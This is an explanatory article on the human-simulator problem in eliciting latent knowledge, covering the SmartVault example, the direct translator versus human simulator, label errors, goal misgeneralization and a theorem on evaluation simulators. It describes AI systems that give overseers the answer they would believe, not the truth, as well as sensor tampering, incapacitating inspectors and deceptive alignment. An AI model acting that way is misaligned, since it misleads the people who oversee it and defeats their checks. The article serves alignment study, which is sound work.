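# The human-simulator problem in eliciting latent knowledge: a fault in the training signal or in what the model learns

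## The two reporters and the terms of the dispute

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a machine learning model to report information that it uses to make its predictions but does not state in its outputs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their designers want. The obvious solution is to train the model on questions that people have already answered. ARC argued that a model trained this way may learn to predict what a person would say instead of reporting what it knows, and called such a model a human simulator. ARC described the problem with an example, but it is harder to settle exactly what has gone wrong when training produces a human simulator.

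### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that uses sensors and mechanical devices to protect a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the devices well enough to stop a skilled robber, so an AI system operates them.

That system relies on a predictor, a model trained to forecast what the camera will show. Given the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, the predictor generates a video of what would follow if the system carried them out. People rate these predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video would be rated highly. A person can follow some of these sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated, so the rater can judge them only by the video.

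Suppose the search finds a plan that ends with the diamond gone, but the camera still shows it on its pedestal because someone has tampered with the camera. The raters see a diamond and approve. This is an evaluator blind spot, meaning that the person or process giving the labels cannot tell a good outcome from one that only looks good. The search makes this problem worse because it selects for videos that look good, and a plan that fakes the video scores as well as one that stops the thief.

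More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues doubted that they would help against a system capable of sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also disliked the idea of an arms race in which the owner keeps adding sensors to guard the diamond against the vault's own AI. Even a human inspector is only another sensor, since in the worst case the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

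They looked instead to the predictor, which could hardly have forecast the doctored footage correctly unless its internal computation registered the tampering somewhere. If the owner could ask the predictor whether the video shows what is really in the room, a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the tampering worked.

ARC added a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Training it is difficult because people would get many of the most important questions wrong. ARC's starting proposal therefore uses only easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is crude enough for a person to notice. People label these cases, and the training signal consists of their labels and the loss that penalizes departures from them. The designers hope that a reporter that answers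 easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

### Two models of one room

Whether that hope is justified depends on how the predictor and the people represent the room. ARC specified this in a test case where both reason with a Bayes net.

A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first: whether the camera shows a diamond depends on whether a diamond is there and on whether the camera works. Each node carries a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Multiplied together, these give the probability of any complete state of affairs:

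P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

Running such a net forward, from causes to effects, is easy. Inference works backward from observations to their probable causes, and it can take a great deal of computation because many combinations of hidden causes could explain the same video.

In the test case, the predictor fixes two nodes, the footage before the actions and the actions. It then infers the probabilities of everything else, including the later footage. The people who label the data have their own, smaller net. They see the actions and the footage from before and after them, infer what happened, and read the answer to a question off the relevant nodes.

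The two nets need not contain the same concepts. A person may have one node for the location of the diamond, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have a node for each point in space, recording what is there. This is a mild ontology mismatch, meaning that the model represents the world in concepts that do not correspond to human ones. The Alignment Research Center, announcing its work in *ARC's first technical report*, described learning to map between the two sets of concepts as the core difficulty.

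### "Is the diamond in the room?"

Take the theft with the doctored camera and put this one question to two possible reporters.

The direct translator starts from what the predictor has inferred. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond at coordinates inside the robber's pack, and sets the person's node for the diamond's location to that value. It then reads off the answer, which is no. The false video makes no difference because the translator doesn't use it to work out the answer.

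The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor. It runs the person's inference on them to work out what that person would conclude. The video shows a diamond on a pedestal, and nothing in the actions would look suspicious to a person, so the simulator answers yes.

In symbols, let v₁ and v₂ stand for the footage before and after the actions, a for the actions, z for everything the predictor has inferred, and h for the nodes of the human net. Let c be the translation from the predictor's concepts into human ones. For a question q, the two reporters compute:

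- direct translator: Answer(q, c(z))
- human simulator: Answer(q, P_human(h | v₁, a, v₂))

The direct translator fills in the human net with what the person ought to believe, and the human simulator fills it in with what the person would believe. In most situations, these beliefs are the same.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Could it be in the training data, correctly labeled? |
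|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind doctored footage | Diamond | No | Yes | No, people would label it wrongly |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* makes the same comparison with two worlds that produce identical video. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, while the direct translator's answers differ. The human simulator draws on the same predictor as the direct translator, but does not use the information about the theft in the predictor's internal state.

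If the people labeling the easy cases never make a mistake, the two reporters give the same answers throughout training and so have the same loss. The data then gives gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce the loss, no basis for arriving at one rather than the other. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the outcome to a coin flip. In practice, training probably favors one of the two, because every training procedure has an inductive bias, a tendency to pick one model over others that fit the data equally well. Designers can try to shift this bias with a regularizer, a penalty added to the loss to favor models with some chosen property, such as simplicity or speed.

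A reporter can also learn to predict the verdicts of another AI system, or of a committee of people with AI assistants, if either one checks its answers. The general form is an evaluation simulator, and the human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is human.

### How ARC judges a proposal

ARC's researchers arrived at the human simulator through a game with two roles. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works there and how people answer questions. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that world, and the breaker replies with a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can object that the scenario is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter. The breaker has to find another scenario if the objection holds; otherwise, the builder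 needs a new strategy. The breaker defeated the strategy of training on easy questions by describing the Bayes-net world and offering the human simulator as the bad reporter.

Under this worst-case standard, one plausible failure defeats a proposal, however unlikely that failure may be. Christiano and colleagues expected real neural networks to mix heuristics, deduction and much else, rather than perform inference in a single Bayes net. But a predictor that uses a single Bayes net is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, so a strategy meant to work for any predictor has to work for that one too. They chose this standard because they feared that a method that works on AI systems of human ability might break down soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. They also thought testing strategies on paper was quicker than building each one.

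The breaker must describe a case where the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. Swapping the diamond for a fake meets these conditions, but a puzzle about whether a chair repaired piece by piece is still the same chair does not. ARC also set aside contrived reporters, such as one that answers correctly until 2022 and then outputs "banana", because ARC thought ordinary regularization would deal with them.

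A lost round therefore shows only that training could produce the human simulator, not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that the reporter would turn out honest, since the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent. An experiment in which a model generalizes honestly is relevant to how much anyone should worry about the problem, but it does not refute the argument.

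### Earlier versions of the problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment, had described much the same problem in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, probably around 2016, when his companion piece *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* appeared. In his example, the task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of a webcam, and another presses a button whenever there seems to be a strawberry on the pedestal. The presses are meant to pick out strawberries, but they also pick out things that make the second person think of a strawberry, and events that end with someone or something pressing the button. A convincing plastic strawberry fits both of these other descriptions. Yudkowsky emphasized errors in the labels, which favor the descriptions causally closer to the button press. ARC considered his problem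 essentially the same as its own.

Christiano had been working toward the two reporters in a series of posts earlier in 2021. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, he imagined a system that is given a few days of video and answers questions about what comes next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. His intended model has a model of the world and aSway of translating it into natural language. The "instrumental model" has a similar model of the world but uses it to predict what answer the people producing the training data would give. Suppose both models contain the fact that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow. When asked, the intended model reports the blackmail, but the instrumental model omits it if the people producing the training data would have missed it.

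Christiano gave two reasons why training might produce the instrumental model. It fits the labels even where people make mistakes, and it may be simpler. In his illustration, the model of the world takes N bits to specify, say a trillion. Rules for translating it into natural language might take another 10,000 bits, while a pointer to "whatever answer people enter into the training set" might take only 1,000, because a good model of the world already includes the people. A training procedure that favors short descriptions would then select the instrumental model, at N + 1,000 bits, over one that translates, at N + 10,000.

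His proposed remedy was to offset the length of the translation with bits saved in specifying the world model. He would train a model with both kinds of output, first specifying both along with half of the world model, which takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. The rest, including the facts about how people behave, would then be filled in on condition that the two outputs agree on a set of carefully labeled questions. Very few ways of filling in human behavior would meet this condition, because people would have to use language correctly. If only one in 2^10,000 would, the condition saves 10,000 bits, and the total comes to N + 1,000. This only ties with the dishonest alternative, so better labels would have to break the tie in favor of honesty. Christiano did not expect the details to survive, and *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up by a researcher who worked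 on the idea with him, identified many problems with it and patches for some.

In his next post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano argued that replacing "predict what people would say" with some other loss function does not remove the difficulty, because a model can learn to game that loss function too. Such a model is the evaluation simulator. He thought this gaming was closely related to deceptive alignment, but he often had in mind a model that games the loss for its own sake and not to gain influence. He also reported that many of the machine learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected capable models to generalize in the honest way, which made it worth looking for cases where the models would not.

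### Outer and inner alignment

The vocabulary for such failures comes mostly from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper is about trained models that are themselves optimizers, meaning that they search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the model. Such a system involves two objectives, the one used in training and the one the model ends up pursuing. Outer alignment is the problem of finding a training objective whose optimum is what the designers want. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained model to pursue that objective.

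Their example of an inner failure is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. It may learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and the difference appears only when it meets a blue door. Deceptive alignment is a more worrying case. Unlike the agent that goes to red things, a deceptively aligned model behaves well in training as part of a plan to serve its other goals.

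Researchers later described the red-door pattern without assuming that the model is an optimizer. They call it goal misgeneralization, in which a model that did well in training competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated it in CoinRun, a simple video game. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

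Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. They argue that two versions of a model can both score well on the training data but behave differently on new data, and that inductive bias and chance determine which one training produces. For them, a case counts only if the feedback was correct and the model's behavior fits a goal, whether or not the model represents that goal internally. In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a partner that took a wrong order, it kept following and collected repeated penalties, although the designers had only ever rewarded the right order.

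That requirement makes the human simulator hard to classify. On the easy questions every label may be correct, as in CoinRun, and the failure appears only on questions outside the training data. But the labels also record human judgment, so training on them rewards a reporter for predicting that judgment. Both diagnoses can apply at once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the case in which designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system also generalizes badly from it. ARC presented ELK chiefly as a step toward outer alignment but hoped it would also help with inner alignment.

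### Where the fault might lie

The dispute is about whether a human simulator results from a fault in the training signal or in what the model learned from it. One view is that the labels are at fault, because they record what people conclude rather than what is true, so a model that learns to simulate people has learned what the labels taught it. Another is that the model generalized badly. The labels were correct wherever people gave them, but the model applied the wrong rule to cases that nobody could label. A third is that the data could not have determined which reporter the model learned, because both fit it perfectly, and that the solution is to change how training selects between models that fit equally well.

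## The case that the labels are at fault

A reporter gets its lowest loss by matching its labels. In the SmartVault, those labels come from people who watched the footage, looked at the actions and drew a conclusion. The human simulator goes through the same steps. Christiano and colleagues therefore call it "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", and on this view training worked as it should when it produced a human simulator.

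When the people labeling the data are right, a model gets the same loss whether it predicts their conclusions or reports the truth. The losses differ when the labelers make a mistake that a model could predict.

### Twenty wrong labels in ten thousand

Suppose people label 10,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the diamond is in the room, and they get 9,980 of them right. In each of the other 20 cases, a thief has stolen the diamond and propped up a photograph of it in front of the camera. The photograph fools the labelers, so they label all 20 cases "yes", even though the predictor's internal state represents the theft each time.

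The direct translator answers no in these 20 cases, and each answer counts as an error, so its error rate is 0.2 percent. The human simulator answers yes and has no errors. Gradient descent reduces the loss, so the 20 labels favor the simulator. More labels from the same people would not help, because a million of them would contain about 2,000 mistakes, all in the same direction.

If the designers remove the 20 bad labels, both reporters score perfectly and the data no longer favors either. The simulator's advantage also depends on the kind of mistake the labelers make. If the 20 errors were random slips, nothing in the footage or the actions would predict them, and the simulator would miss them as often as the translator does.

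| What happens to the 20 labels | Errors counted against the direct translator | Errors counted against the human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| They contain a predictable mistake | 20 | 0 |
| They contain random slips | 20 | 20 |
| The designers remove them | 0 | 0 |
| Someone who knows what happened corrects them | 0 | 20 |

The last row is what designers would like to have, since only there does the data favor honesty.

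Even predictable labeling mistakes are consistent with reporters other than the human simulator. If photographs placed in front of the camera are the only trick that fools the labelers, a reporter can get a perfect score by answering yes whenever it detects one and translating honestly everywhere else. That single exception is easy to learn. But if there are hundreds of unrelated tricks, the list of exceptions grows long, and a model of how the labelers reason becomes a more compact way to cover them all. The case against the labels therefore gets stronger as the labelers' mistakes become more varied, provided that they stay predictable.

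### Why the last link in the chain fits best

Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion by tracing how a label is produced. In his strawberry example on Arbital, a farm grows a strawberry, one person puts it on a pedestal, and a second person presses a button to label it. The designers want the system to learn a concept from early in this chain, the strawberry itself, but the data records only the last event, the button press.

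A concept from late in the chain reflects everything before it. "Whatever gets the button pressed" includes strawberries, because strawberries usually lead to a press, but the concept of a strawberry contains no information about what happens between the pedestal and the button. The later concept therefore fits the labels at least as well as the earlier one, and fits better whenever something goes wrong in between.

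In Yudkowsky's example of something going wrong, the second person slips on a banana peel and her finger hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Nothing about strawberries or her beliefs explains this label. To fit the labels as well as possible, a system has to learn that positive labels are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control room floor. The mistake is predictable to a system that can see the floor and random to one that cannot. The same labels can therefore give a model with more information a good reason to prefer the later concept, while giving a model with less information no reason to prefer it.

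Letting the system run its own tests doesn't help either, because every result still depends on the button signal, whose reliability is in doubt. If the system makes a plastic strawberry good enough to fool the second person, she presses the button, and the result confirms that the plastic one counts. If it presses the button itself when she sees no strawberry, the result favors the hypothesis that only the press matters.

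Yudkowsky also expected the problem to appear late. A weak system may be able to model strawberries but not the psychology of the person at the button, so "strawberry" is the concept it has that best fits the training signal. Once the system can model her, it has access to a concept that fits better, but by then the designers may have concluded from early tests that it had learned the right one.

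Designers could try to forbid any concept that refers to the person or the button. Yudkowsky worried that the system might still pick out strawberries by properties of the object so intricate that, together, they amount to a model of how she would react to it. He thought machine learning might be able to deal with this, perhaps through an algorithm that keeps everything it infers about her in one part of its model, or a cap on the complexity of the strawberry concept once the system has learned it well enough. He was describing the limit of very advanced systems when he said he expected the best classifier to rely on a model of the person.

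### Theorem 5.1

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this reasoning into a theorem about causal diagrams of an agent, its environment and its evaluator. Under their definitions, if the evaluator's mistakes in training are learnable, then no robustly capable agent is honest, and all such agents are evaluation simulators (Theorem 5.1). "Agent" here covers any system that answers questions, including one with no goals in the outside world.

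The evaluator is whatever checks the answers. It makes its best guess about the truth from what it can observe, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise.

A mistake is learnable if the agent's observations point to one answer as the truth and to another as the evaluator's verdict. Let o stand for everything the agent observes when someone asks it a question, Y for the true answer and E for the evaluator's answer. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, for at least one question in at least one of the training distributions (the kinds of situation available for training),

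arg max P(E = y | o) ≠ arg max P(Y = y | o)

where "arg max" means the value of y with the highest probability. If the photograph fools nine labelers out of ten, the most likely verdict is yes and the most likely truth is no, so the mistake is learnable. If it fools only three out of ten, the most likely verdict is still the truth, and an agent that has to give a single answer loses nothing by being honest. Taking the majority verdict of several labelers would therefore remove the second kind of error but make the first kind even more predictable.

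An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward. The general definition requires this under every shift in the environment, and the formal version of the theorem requires it on the training distributions. This condition is so demanding that the direct translator in the 10,000-label example fails to meet it, even though it agrees with 99.8 percent of the labels.

An answer is honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable. An agent is honest only if all its answers are, so by this definition, reproducing even one predictable mistake makes it dishonest.

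The proof starts with a question on which the evaluator makes a learnable mistake. The agent earns the most reward by giving the evaluator's answer, and a robustly capable agent always does what earns the most reward. To show that the agent believes something else, Friedl and colleagues use an earlier result by two of them, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, that an agent able to adapt well to every shift in its environment must have learned an accurate causal model of that environment. Such an agent is dishonest because it assigns the highest probability to the truth but gives the evaluator's answer.

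This borrowed result applies to almost all environments with one decision and one reward in which the best policy depends on the state of the world and the agent's answer affects only its reward. It doesn't cover a system whose answers help decide what happens in the vault. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside ontology mismatch. They further assume that the evaluator has an accurate model of the world and errs only because it observes too little. They call this second assumption overly optimistic. An evaluator with false beliefs about the world could also err in other ways.

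The evaluator's mistakes are the ones that matter, and an agent that is sometimes wrong can still have every reason to be honest. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a football referee who relies on linesmen and earns a reward for each call that an infallible video review confirms. He does best by making the call he thinks most likely to be right, even if the linesmen are wrong 1 percent of the time. But if the reviewers always misjudge offside from one camera, a referee who learns this can earn more by making the wrong offside call whenever they will use that camera.

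The theorem depends heavily on its definition of "capable". If capability is the ability to earn the highest reward, and the reward goes to the evaluator's answer, then an honest agent must fall short wherever the evaluator is predictably wrong. The theorem does not show that gradient descent will reach that optimum. A real training run stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and it may stop at an honest reporter that scores 0.2 percent below the optimum. Being optimal on the training distributions also does not determine what an agent does elsewhere. The reporter with a special exception for photographs is optimal on the 10,000 questions, but it would still report a theft that a different trick had hidden from the labelers.

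The theorem establishes that no training algorithm can make an honest agent optimal while the learnable mistakes remain. For labels without mistakes, Friedl and colleagues have only the weaker result that training may produce the evaluation simulator.

### Asking someone who knows what happened

If wrong labels favor the simulator, right labels on hard questions should favor the translator, as in the last row of the table. To get those labels, the designers need cases that would fool an observer but whose outcome someone else knows. Christiano and colleagues looked for such cases in three ways, each meant to get correct labels for harder questions than the one before. New kinds of simulator would match the labels from the first two, and the third could leave people with no clear way to label anything except the footage itself.

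The first proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. An operator knows more about a plan than an observer does, even if the two are equally intelligent, because the operator chose it. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around 9. The observer checks 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates the observer will give wrong answers in training, while the direct translator will be right whenever the predictor has understood the trick.

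The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough human. The operator's plan used only ideas that people have, so an observer who had checked all hundred weaknesses would have spotted it. A reporter could carry out this search within the human Bayes net. Some searches are infeasible, such as running through every possible message behind an encrypted text, but the reporter only has to search as well as the predictor to match the direct translator. If the predictor forecast the doctored footage correctly, it must have identified the weakness, so the reporter can identify it too. If the predictor missed the weakness, the direct translator will also give the wrong answer.

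The two reporters can still give different answers after training. The vault's AI might corrupt the camera's memory through some property of transistors that no human knows about. The direct translator would report this, but a human would not discover it, however thorough they were. Christiano and colleagues add that if a human operator carried out such an attack, it would probably be by accident, so the operator would be as surprised as the observer. A model that predicts what the operator would say would therefore not mention the attack.

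Christiano and colleagues next proposed improving human understanding. People learn about the world by reading, experimenting and weighing arguments, which the paper calls "doing science", and AI assistants could help them do it much faster. Because the assistants might be untrustworthy, researchers have proposed methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which people and AI systems divide a hard task into smaller ones until a person can check the pieces. Christiano and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that these methods work and that the assistants honestly describe what they find. An operator with such help could build and label plans that no unaided human would understand, and a simulator of unaided humans would get those labels wrong.

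Christiano and colleagues object this time that the assistants may need too much computation. Gradient descent produced the predictor by making whatever adjustments improved its forecasts. Science proceeds by changes that people can follow, and it may not reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. For example, training a model to explain why a particular protein folds as it does could easily take much more computation than training a more powerful version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts how proteins fold. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that needs only slightly more computation than building the vault's AI without any safeguards, because otherwise developers will be tempted to skip it. Within that limit, the assistants might not be able to teach people everything the predictor knows. If they can't, the bad reporter simulates the best-informed humans that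 the available computation can produce, and it matches every label those humans give.

Imitative generalization, a third and more speculative approach, tries to close this gap by having humans use the results of gradient descent directly. The method learns to predict what forecasts people would make if they changed their picture of the world in different ways. It searches for the change that makes those forecasts most accurate, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. People then adopt the best change and use it to operate the vault and label the results. If this works as intended, their understanding is as good as any that gradient descent could have found with the same amount of computation.

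This fails if the best model of the world leaves out the things people ask about. The designers hope the search will add a better account of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the most accurate net may not contain those nodes, and then people could forecast the video very well but couldn't say whether the diamond is still there. The net could also keep a node called "diamond" but change its meaning, which could be worse because people might not notice.

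Christiano and colleagues didn't think this made the problem hopeless. They imagined aliens giving us the code that runs our universe, along with a program that turns it into video. Working out the code by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but people who could watch it run might need only a few years to find the parts that correspond to everyday objects. The right match could be obvious once they found it. If people can recognize the right match, that ability might provide a loss function for training a reporter. But nobody has described how people would recognize it for any net they might receive, so they would still face the original problem of how to read "the diamond is in the room" off a model that forecasts well.

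These counterexamples rule out better data as a solution under ARC's worst-case standard, but they don't show that it is useless. In many worlds, an operator who labels their own tricks might be enough. If a powerful system arrived with little warning, Christiano and colleagues would use debate and amplification as far as possible, along with deliberately tricky inputs, a few extremely careful labels, and labelers who are likely to make different mistakes.

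The three attempts also change what it means to blame the labels. In the photograph example, 20 labels were false. The problem in the counterexamples is that no label covers an attack beyond the best evaluator's understanding, even if every label in the training data is true. Designers can correct a false label once they find it, but to add a missing one they need somebody who knows the answer.

### How many errors training can tolerate

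False labels alone would be enough to produce the simulator, though ARC put them in an appendix. Christiano and colleagues accept that any systematic error gives the human simulator a lower loss than the direct translator. They note that others, such as Yudkowsky, regard this as the core of the problem. They disagree with them about how hard it would be to fix, and list several ways to reduce the errors or limit their effect.

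Their first suggestion is a more forgiving loss. If training rewards an exact match with what people say, a reporter that models people gains an advantage from every arbitrary feature of human answers, including word choice. The designers can instead generate a second answer to each question and ask a person to compare the two. The reporter's answer has a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. This loss should rarely penalize an honest answer for its phrasing. Probabilities are harder to compare, because if the diamond does stay in the room, a forecast of 10 percent is not unambiguously worse than one of 90 percent. Christiano and colleagues think designers can get around this, for instance by drawing many samples from the model.

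A forgiving loss would still penalize the translator for answering "no" in the photograph case, because the labelers are sure that the diamond is there and would judge "no" to be unambiguously worse than "yes". For confident mistakes like this, Christiano and colleagues propose an AI critic that points out ways a person's judgment might be wrong. If the critic suggests that the object on the pedestal could be a photograph, the labeler can decline to answer, and the case is left out of the data. This can happen often without harm, as long as enough cases remain where people are justifiably confident.

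Such a critic has an easier task than the reporter, so it does not already solve the original problem, even though it reveals something people had missed. It only has to raise a possibility, and a false alarm loses only one label. Christiano and colleagues argue that a system that can predict events, human judgments and the truth should have little trouble seeing where people go wrong. They concede that a sophisticated enough AI could probably make people doubt anything, and they rely on methods such as debate and amplification to prevent this.

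The more data training needs, the lower the error rate it can tolerate. If 10,000 labels are enough to train the honest reporter, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 will do, because the designers can then expect the set to contain no errors. If they need a billion, the rate has to be around one in a billion, and Christiano and colleagues consider even this possible with enough care and paranoia. The labelers in the photograph example make 20 errors in 10,000, which is 20 times the first limit and two million times the second.

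Learning from fewer labels would relax the requirement, but some ways of speeding up learning can also make a human simulator easier to learn. A reporter that shares parameters with the predictor may learn faster because it can reuse the predictor's model of people, which is exactly what a human simulator needs. In the hardest cases, the honest reporter is also complicated compared with the predictor, so learning it may take a lot of data whatever the method.

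Taking extreme care with a billion labels would be expensive, so Christiano and colleagues suggest concentrating that care on the labels that matter most. If a few labels determine which reporter training finds, they should have an unusually large influence on the result. Designers could set aside some situations where the two reporters disagree, then use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's behavior, to find the labels most responsible for wrong answers in those situations. They could discard those labels or recheck them more carefully.

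This would probably find the 20 photographs, but discarding them helps only if training on the remaining 9,980 labels produces the direct translator. If it would still produce the human simulator, the bad labels were not responsible for it.

For the same reason, Christiano and colleagues want to start with the case of perfect labels. The simplest training method might produce the simulator even then, so designers will probably need a different one. Until they have it, they cannot say what data it will need or what "perfect" would mean. Christiano and colleagues also expect that a method that favors the honest reporter would still do so if the data contained a few mistakes. How many mistakes it could tolerate depends on how strongly it favors the honest reporter, which nobody knows yet.

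The effect of the wrong labels can be roughly estimated in bits, the unit Christiano used in his earlier illustration. Specifying which 20 of 10,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong takes about 205 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 20 labels from 10,000. Suppose training selects the reporter that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the reporter and a list of the labels it gets wrong. Training then still selects the direct translator, despite the photographs, if it is at least 205 bits shorter than the human simulator. In Christiano's illustration, the direct translator was 9,000 bits longer, so training would have selected the human simulator even with perfect labels.

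This is a good reason to study perfect labels first, but it doesn't show that designers can obtain them. Christiano and colleagues' report proposes its remedies without testing them. Systematic errors are also hard to count. The usual check is to have a second person label the same cases and see how often the two disagree. This catches accidental slips, but the photograph fools the second person too, and two identical mistakes look like a reliable label. A team could measure an error rate of one in a billion and still have thousands of predictable mistakes in its data. Critics and labelers with different weaknesses would find some of these, but nobody could be sure how many were left.

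Where predictable mistakes remain in the labels, the case against the labels is sound, because the loss favors the human simulator over the direct translator. Removing all of these mistakes would only give the two reporters equal loss.

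## The case that generalization is at fault

When the labels contain no predictable mistakes, the training signal favors neither reporter. The human simulator answers the training questions correctly because people do, and it does harm only when someone asks about a theft that nobody could detect. Those who blame generalization therefore argue that the labels were right and that the model used the wrong rule to extend them to new cases.

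Christiano initially hoped the model would learn the right rule. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* gives the example of a system that buys a stock because it expects a merger. He wanted the system to mention the merger when asked, even if it had been trained only on questions that people can answer reliably.

Correct examples can fit more than one rule. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten examples of how to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and in each the model asked the user for their values and then gave the result. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, even though the prompt included an instruction to give the result once all the values were known.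 The examples fit "ask at least one question" as well as they fit "ask for whatever is unknown".

The human simulator's mistakes are harder to catch than an obviously silly question like "What's 6?" because they occur exactly where people would make them too. Friedl and colleagues illustrate their theorem about perfect labels with an example of this kind. They also have a theorem about mistaken labels, which supports the case against the signal.

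### The engineer and the midpoint function

An agent learns to judge whether snippets of code are correct. A human engineer labels the training snippets, which are simple enough that her labels are always correct. Later, the agent has to judge adversarial snippets, which contain failures too subtle for her to find.

One of these might be a function that finds the midpoint of two whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum. The engineer reads it, tries it on a few pairs and finds nothing wrong. But many programming languages store whole numbers in a fixed amount of space, and the sum of two very large numbers may not fit. The function then returns a wrong result, sometimes a negative number.

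An agent that knows this could answer "incorrect", because the function fails, or "correct", because that is what the engineer would say. Either policy would have given the right answer for every training snippet.

### Drawing the example as a diagram

Friedl and colleagues describe the situation with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net whose arrows stand for causes. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines the diagram as having structure nodes for the environment, decision nodes for the agent's choices and utility nodes for its rewards. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe when it chooses. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows.

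In the code example, Y is whether the snippet is correct, D is the agent's answer, E is the engineer's verdict and U is the reward. Arrows run from D and E to U, because the reward depends on whether the answer matches the verdict. The agent observes o, which includes the snippet and the question.

The probabilities in the diagram vary with the kind of snippet. Friedl and colleagues call each version of the environment a distribution, written σ. Changing the distribution can change a node's probability table and which arrows lead into that node. An arrow runs from Y to E for easy snippets, because the engineer can tell whether the code works, but not for adversarial snippets, where she has to judge by appearances.

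S is the set of distributions the developers can train on, which here contains the easy snippets. A policy gives the probability of each answer for each possible observation, and an agent is a rule that assigns a policy to every distribution, including those outside S. Two agents can therefore behave identically throughout training and still differ in what they would do with snippets they have never seen.

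A variable is observable if the developers have access to its value, and latent if they don't. A training objective can depend only on observable variables. The developers can observe whether an easy snippet is correct, so they can reward correct answers about it. They can't do this for the midpoint function, because its correctness is latent. The agent's beliefs are usually latent too, so the developers can't directly reward it for saying what it believes.

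### Why correct labels reward honesty in training

The natural substitute for rewarding honest answers is to reward truthful ones and hope that honesty follows. A truthful answer is correct, but an honest one only has to be the agent's best guess. Friedl and colleagues distinguish the two by using one diagram for how the environment works and another for how the agent represents it.

In another version of the football example, the referee wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. He ignores their correct report that a goal was onside and disallows it. His decision is honest but wrong. Likewise, an agent that had never learned how computers store numbers would be honest if it called the midpoint function correct. An agent that knew about the failure and gave the same answer would be dishonest, although nobody could tell from the answer alone which agent had given it.

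However, for capable agents with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the true ones (Theorem 4.1). Like Theorem 5.1, this relies on a result from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They measured capability by regret, the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy, and showed that the agent's causal model becomes exact as its regret falls to zero.

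Suppose the agent's observations are enough to identify the true answer, and let δ be its regret. Friedl and colleagues show that the agent then gives the true answer a probability of at least 1 − Cδ, where C is a constant for the diagram. When Cδ is below one half, the agent considers the true answer more likely than any other, so telling the truth and saying what it believes produce the same answer.

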